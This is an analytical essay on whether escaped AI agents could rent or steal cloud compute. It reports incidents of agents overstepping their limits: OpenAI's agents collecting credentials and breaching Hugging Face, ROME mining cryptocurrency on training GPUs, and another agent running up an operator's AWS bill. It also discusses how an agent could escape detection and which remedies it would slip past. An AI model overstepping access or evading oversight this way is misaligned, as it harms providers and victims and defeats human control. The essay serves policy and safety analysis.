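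Of these cases, Christian Posta's comes closest to an agent opening an account. His agent signed him up for AWS services after he asked it to fix his computer. The agent was acting for a customer AWS could identify. If the sign-up brought only the free plan's credit, it was worth at most $200.

| Incident | Whose account or machines | Did the agent open the account? | What it supplied | For how long | Use |
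|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, May | Two Hugging Face users | No | Two small web applications | Unknown | Relaying web requests |
| OpenAI's agents, July: Modal | A Modal customer | No | An application that ran code; size not published | About 86 hours | Relaying traffic, running attack code |
| OpenAI's agents, July: storage | A user of an unnamed service | No | Storage | 9–13 July | Holding data and tools |
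| OpenAI's agents, July: Hugging Face | Hugging Face | No | 41 workers and control of a cluster | 11–13 July | Collecting credentials and data |
| ROME | Its developers | No | Some training GPUs; number not published | Not published | Mining cryptocurrency |
| DN42 scan | The agent's operator | No | $6,531 of AWS services | About a day | Scanning a network |
| Posta | Posta | It signed him up for services | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

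### How much the missing case proves

None of these agents is known to have opened an outside account by itself and run a model there. Rohini Gaonkar's coding agent opened an AWS account, but Gaonkar had asked it to. Bollinger and colleagues also had no confirmed case to work from.

The value of this absence depends on how likely anyone would be to notice a case and publish it. If there have been *N* cases, and each had the same chance *p* of becoming public, then

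*chance that none becomes public = (1 − p)^N*

If the chance of hearing about each case were 50%, ten cases would all stay hidden only about once in a thousand times. If it were 10%, all ten would stay hidden 35% of the time, and it would take 29 cases to bring the chance of hearing about at least one to 95%. Both percentages are invented, but the incidents above give some idea of which is closer to the real one.

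OpenAI was slow to recognize what its agents were doing, even though it was monitoring them on its own machines. An agent posted the first note on an internal message board on 12 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, and the staff decided that the test could continue. In early July, the agents crashed the package server by overloading it. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

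People discovered the other cases because ROME set off a firewall and the DN42 agent ran up charges on its operator's card. An agent that paid modest bills on time would do neither, and would look to its cloud provider like any other small customer. If the provider closed the account for a false name, it would probably record the case as ordinary fraud. Some of the 550,000 free trials that Stripe blocked could have come from agents without anyone knowing.

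Detection has improved since July, at least at OpenAI. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It has also searched the records of millions of past runs for misbehaviour, so the lack of reported outside sign-ups is stronger evidence there than elsewhere. These checks cover only agents that OpenAI runs itself. Nobody has comparable records for open-weight models that other people run on rented machines.

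The absence of recorded cases is stronger evidence about large models than small ones. A frontier-scale copy would cost at least $11,520 a month, so someone would have to receive that money or pursue an unpaid bill. A scaffold on a $25 server that calls a cheap hosted model could run for months without costing any one company enough to prompt an investigation.

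## The dispute over whether compute would hold an agent back

Researchers have no confirmed case to study, so they have had to argue from hardware and prices about how far an escaped agent could get. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, in 2024 and again after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. Sceptics there think a shortage of compute would keep such agents marginal. Their opponents think agents could get enough compute to survive and that getting rid of all of them would be very hard.

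### Renting like any other customer

The sceptics see payment as the agent's weak point. An agent might make money from crime, which is hard to prevent, but it would then have to spend that money on GPUs, and one sceptic thought this step would be relatively easy to block.

An opponent replied that blocking it would mean controlling who can rent or buy servers with eight H100s, which a great many companies now supply. Another participant said they had rented three of these servers the week before without an identity check. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs three servers, which cost $48 an hour in total at the marketplace price. They would also have to be in the same building and connected by fast links.

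This is only one anecdote, but it fits how marketplaces that ask for little proof of identity work. The sceptics have a stronger case with the large clouds, where a new account's GPU quota is often zero. Their claim is also partly about what governments could do if they tried, and a market that is open today could be much less open after a serious incident.

Sceptics add that agents become easier to find as they grow. A customer renting one server for $11,520 a month looks like a small start-up, but one renting a thousand pays $11.5 million a month and probably deals with a salesperson at the provider. Their opponents answer that agents could work in many small, independent groups, as criminal hackers often do. This answer is much stronger for small models than for large ones, because a group running a small model needs only one GPU, at $1,440 a month, while a group running a frontier-scale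 model must pay for all the servers needed to hold it.

### The 5 TB guess and the Agent-2 exchange

One of the opponents guessed that a future frontier model's weights might take up 5 TB at 4 bits, and that eight to twelve servers with eight H100s each could run it. By the earlier formula, a 5 TB model has 10 trillion parameters, ten times as many as the reference model and 3.6 times as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Eight servers have 5,120 GB of memory, which barely holds the weights. If the actual files were a fifth larger than the formula gives, as they are for Kimi K2.6, the agent would need ten servers, which would cost about $115,000 a month on a marketplace and $461,000 at a large cloud's list price.

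The same participant thought that ordinary data-centre connections of 1 gigabyte a second would be enough to link the servers. Another estimated the throughput for a model stored at 8 bits and split across 20 servers, with a quarter of its parameters active for each token. Each token sends about 32 kilobytes from one server to the next, so a link can carry at most 30,000 tokens a second, and perhaps half that in practice. The participant called this borderline but thought it would probably work. The GPUs would be busy perhaps 20–25% of the time, which the participant considered not bad. The link could limit a model much more if it used a smaller share of its parameters for each token.

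But that is a problem for someone trying to get full value from the hardware. Fifteen thousand tokens a second is enough for about 260 of the very active agents described earlier, and a single agent would barely use the link. Ten servers in one data centre, half a millisecond apart, could generate up to 19 tokens a second for one agent running a 10-trillion-parameter model if a quarter of its parameters were active. If only 3.2% were active, as in the reference model, the limit would be about 90.

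A similar exchange concerned *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds increasingly capable AI systems. In January 2027, one of these, Agent-2, becomes able to escape, survive and copy itself. *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’* objects that Agent-2 seems too costly to run on more than a handful of servers, whose administrators would surely notice it, but adds that this doesn't affect the scenario much.

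A reply used the scenario's own numbers, in which OpenBrain has about 15% of the world's AI computing power and could run roughly a million copies of Agent-2. The reply estimated that one copy therefore needs something like a ten-millionth of the world's AI chips, and that there are probably "a lot" of servers that large, including some at universities.

The reference figures show a mistake in the reply. If the world had 20 million large GPUs, a round number used for illustration, a ten-millionth of them would be two GPUs with 160 GB of memory in total, but the reference model alone needs almost 600 GB. OpenBrain can run so many copies partly because copies on the same server share one set of weights, but the first copy on a new server still needs enough memory for the full set.

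The conclusion still holds after the correction. Twenty million GPUs would fill 2.5 million eight-GPU servers, or 250,000 groups of ten for a 5 TB model. Many suitable machines exist, but most are already in use. The hypothetical marketplace of 10,000 GPUs described earlier had 25 suitable servers free, enough for 25 copies of the reference model but only two of a 5 TB model, and those two only if each group of ten servers is in the same building. The objection is therefore weak if it concerns the total number of machines, but much stronger if it concerns the number an agent could rent in a given week.

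### A small share of the world's GPUs

Sceptics mainly argue that lawful developers would outpace escaped agents. An agent in hiding would have to keep improving as fast as the leading laboratories, with far fewer GPUs, while people tried to shut it down.

The figures strongly support them on training, since a new frontier-scale model takes about 70 million GPU-hours to train. At today's list price, the full amount of Ho Jun Jia's fraud, the largest in the record, would buy 675,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of that total.

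One participant thought that an agent good at hacking might gather more compute than the laboratories have by taking over much of the internet. This seems very unlikely, because most computers are poorly suited to AI. By the earlier estimate, one H100 does as much arithmetic for AI as 4,000 of the two-core machines that PurpleUrchin used, so a million of those machines would equal about 250 H100s, or 31 servers. A gaming PC would contribute much more, but it has too little memory for a large model.

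The opponents mostly concede the point. One of them declined to claim that rogue agents could get 5% of the world's GPUs, thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and expected the agents' position to worsen as companies took more care over newer chips. The opponents defend the narrower claim that agents of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort.

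A sceptic writing in 2026 forecast that rogue agents would never control more than 1% of the computing used to run AI models. If half of the 20 million GPUs are running models, 1% is 100,000 GPUs, enough for 12,500 reference servers. Renting those servers on a marketplace would cost $144 million a month. The forecast therefore allows for far more agents than the known frauds could have paid for.

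An agent might not have to improve its own model. It could download each new open-weight model as it came out, and the best of these was about three months behind the frontier in December. This would keep the agent from falling steadily further behind, though it would never take the lead this way.

The two sides also disagree about what would happen if developers slowed down. One opponent worried that capable agents at large would make a deliberate slowdown harder to sustain, and guessed they might make it 20% less likely to work. A sceptic replied that a world able to coordinate on a slowdown could also coordinate on cutting off the agents' compute. The agents would catch up by themselves only if the slowdown were long. If they could repeat Ho's best three months indefinitely, they would collect 2.6 million GPU-hours a year and need 27 years to train one frontier-scale model. Better training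 methods would shorten that, perhaps by a lot.

### Whether an agent could earn its rent

*The Agentic Clusterfuck* argues on economic grounds that a lone agent could not support itself. Any company that wants more AI labour can start another copy of a model for less than the lone agent must spend to keep running, so the agent can't compete for work. Crime wouldn't support it either, because cartels and intelligence agencies would also use AI, with some of the same advantages.

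On the reference figures, a very active lone agent on its own server pays $77 per million tokens it writes. Amazon charges $3 for Ergo, so a customer choosing on price would never hire the agent.

But the disadvantage comes mostly from an agent working alone. Twenty such agents sharing eight H200s would generate 100 million tokens a day. If H200s also rented for $2 an hour, that would come to $3.84 per million tokens, close to Amazon's price even though Amazon has to make a profit. (Both comparisons ignore the cost of processing the text the models read.) The group would still need to find enough paid work for twenty agents, without a company's reputation or legal standing.

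An agent that calls a hosted model doesn't have this disadvantage, since it pays the same price per token as everyone else. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that, like Charles Parks, leaves its bills unpaid. Such an agent would need little or no income, but it would need a steady supply of new accounts.

### Survival, growth and competition

Some of this disagreement is about facts. If frontier models need 5 TB rather than 500 GB, renting hardware for one copy costs about ten times as much. An agent paying $8 per GPU-hour needs four times the income it would need at $2. Quotas matter as much as model size, and a provider can change them in an afternoon. Better information about closed models and the rental market would narrow these disputes considerably.

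The two sides have different threats in mind, so an estimate of how much compute an agent could gather would not settle the dispute. The sceptics think an agent that merely survives is a nuisance unless it can compete with lawful developers. They worry more about models that companies deploy on purpose, including for AI research, because those models have plenty of GPUs and don't need to open accounts. Their opponents think survival itself matters, because a surviving agent can do harm while it waits for cheaper hardware or better open weights. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* separates three questions about agents that copy their scaffold and notes but not their weights: how hard it is to prevent the copying, how hard it is to shut down the copies, and how much harm the copies would do. Such an agent could be very hard to shut down even if it never competed with anyone.

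Growth falls between survival and competition, and it depends on the agent's profit margin. If every copy reinvests all its income in rent, then

*copies next month = copies this month × income per copy ÷ cost per copy*

An agent that exactly covers its costs survives but never grows. One that earns 10% more than it spends doubles about every seven months, and would take eight years to go from one server to the 12,500 in the 1% example. One that earns twice what it spends would in theory get there in 14 months, but it would run out of customers or free servers first, or somebody would notice. Most of the forum's argument about growth depends on guesses about this margin, for which there is no real evidence.

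### Rules for identifying cloud customers

The remedy governments have discussed most is to make cloud providers identify their customers, as banks must. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would require American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to run a "Customer Identification Program" with procedures for collecting and checking customers' details. The rule would also let the government restrict particular foreign customers' access to American clouds.

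The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) describes two main duties for providers. They would have to identify foreign customers and report on them to the department, and report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in training a large AI model with potentially dangerous uses in cyberattacks. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the second duty applies when a provider has "knowledge" of the transaction. Knowledge includes being aware that such a transaction is highly probable, so a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately not looking.

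The identification duty would apply to an agent much more often than the reporting duty. It covers rented servers of all sizes, including the small ones that run a scaffold, and providers have to question every customer to find out which customers are foreign. The reporting duty covers the training of large models. An agent that downloads a finished model and runs it isn't training anything, and the fine-tuning job described earlier uses about a five-millionth as much computing as a very large training run.

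Neither duty is in force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted in March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from an identity-checking company, still describes the final rule as pending and expects providers to get a year to comply after it is issued. The proposal rested on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked the newer one, on AI, in January 2025. The older one, from the end of his first term, concerns foreign misuse of American clouds.

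VOVE ID also reports that by January 2026 the Bureau had made customer checks a condition of some export licences for advanced AI chips. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its duties mainly on those who develop, supply or use AI systems, rather than on companies that rent out processors.

In December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked Congress to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI on their machines and report suspicious behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Smith presented the checks as an extra layer of protection for open-weight models. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* notes that the 65-page plan is only a proposal, which Smith hopes Congress will pass in the first half of 2027. Microsoft's request for a mandate is further evidence that the 2024 rule never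 took effect.

The plan is narrower than the 2024 rule. *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* (Mills, 2026) reports that the checks would fall on providers selling "frontier-scale compute", and that open-weight and smaller models would be exempt. If frontier-scale compute means the thousands of chips used to train new models, an agent renting eight GPUs would be far below the threshold.

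### What each remedy would reach

Identity checks are one of several available controls. Many providers already use GPU quotas and prepayment, and reporting could cover all large rentals, not just those for training.

| Remedy | Copy of a frontier-scale model | Small model on one GPU | Scaffold calling a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Limited, if the rule covers single servers | Limited only if the rule covers single GPUs | Limited only if the rule covers small servers or model accounts |
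| GPU quotas | Strongly limited on new accounts | Mostly untouched, unless the quota is zero | Untouched |
| Prepayment | No unpaid bills; $384 a day in advance | No unpaid bills; $48 a day in advance | No unpaid bills; about $8 a day in advance with a cheap model |
| Reporting of large rentals | Limited only if the threshold is about eight GPUs | Untouched | Untouched |

Identity checks have the widest possible reach, but they establish only that an account belongs to a real person or company. A coding agent that opens an account with its user's login passes the check, because the user is real. KBY Technologies lists identity for agents among the plan's other ideas. That would address this case more directly, because a provider could tell when software is acting for someone. Better checks might have stopped Ho, who used another man's details, but they might not have stopped Parks, who ran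 up much of his bill through accounts that a provider had approved for larger machines.

Quotas work best against the most alarming case, and they rarely inconvenience honest customers, since few new customers need eight large GPUs on their first day. They do little to limit small models, which need only one GPU.

Prepayment is the only one of the four that would have prevented the largest frauds, since Parks and Ho both relied on providers billing after use. It would also have limited the loss from the agent that spent $6,531 of its operator's money in a day. But it would not stop an agent that has money, and a scaffold calling a cheap model costs so little to run that a small amount of honest work or petty fraud could pay for it.

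Whether a reporting rule would catch an agent depends almost entirely on the rule's threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines how countries could check one another's large-scale AI work, which it defines as thousands of chips used for several months. Even 1,000 chips for two months is 1.44 million GPU-hours, or 250 times what the reference server uses in a month. A reporting rule at that level would catch an agent trying to compete with lawful developers but miss one trying only to survive. The group of ten servers for a 5 TB model has 80 GPUs, so it would also be well below the threshold.

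Lowering the threshold to eight GPUs would catch single copies, but the reports about them would be hard to find among all the others. If 1% of the 20 million GPUs in the earlier example were in single eight-GPU servers rented by separate customers, the rule would produce 25,000 reports a month, nearly all about lawful businesses. A report could help stop an agent only if someone read it while the agent was still using the server.

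### Cost, privacy and displacement

Lawyers Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned cloud companies in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the 2024 proposal's requirements were "potentially burdensome", and compared them to those in finance. They also noted that the proposal would cover many services, including proxies, which relay internet traffic, and the services that translate website names into network addresses.

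The burden depends a lot on what the customer is renting. If a check costs the provider $5, that is 0.04% of a month's rent for the reference server at the marketplace price, but 20% of the first month's rent for a $25 server. A rule limited to large rentals would be cheap, but it would not cover the small model or the scaffold. Covering those would mean checking millions of students, hobbyists and small businesses to find a handful of agents, if there are any.

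Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, also objects on competitive grounds, arguing that Microsoft's plan looks like an attempt to make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Microsoft can absorb the cost of checks more easily than a small marketplace can. The exemptions for smaller and open-weight models partly address this objection, though they help small developers more than small providers.

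Privacy is a harder problem, because every provider that checks identities has to handle people's documents, and a leak would give fraudsters real identities to use. Some people also have good reasons not to tell a foreign company or a government what they are computing. Baker and colleagues recognise that oversight could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They propose limiting it to large-scale computing and using methods that confirm how chips are being used without revealing the customer's data. This is reasonable for a laboratory with thousands of chips, but if a rule also covered people renting a single GPU, they would still have to hand over an identity document.

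The last objection is that customers would switch to providers in other countries. The 2024 proposal covers American providers and their resellers, and one participant in the LessWrong debate argued that agents could still get GPUs as long as some other countries adopted looser rules, perhaps to attract AI talent. An agent would lose very little by moving, since it has no home or staff and a scaffold works about equally well from almost any country.

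Conditions in chip export licences partly address this problem, because they can apply to hardware in data centres that a rule for American clouds would miss. They don't cover chips already sold without such conditions, or gaming cards that people already own. Supporters of the rules can also argue that an imperfect control can be worth having. If checks closed enough marketplaces to raise the price an agent pays from $2 per GPU-hour to $8, a month on the reference server would cost it $46,080 instead of $11,520, though the agent on a $25 server would pay the same as before.
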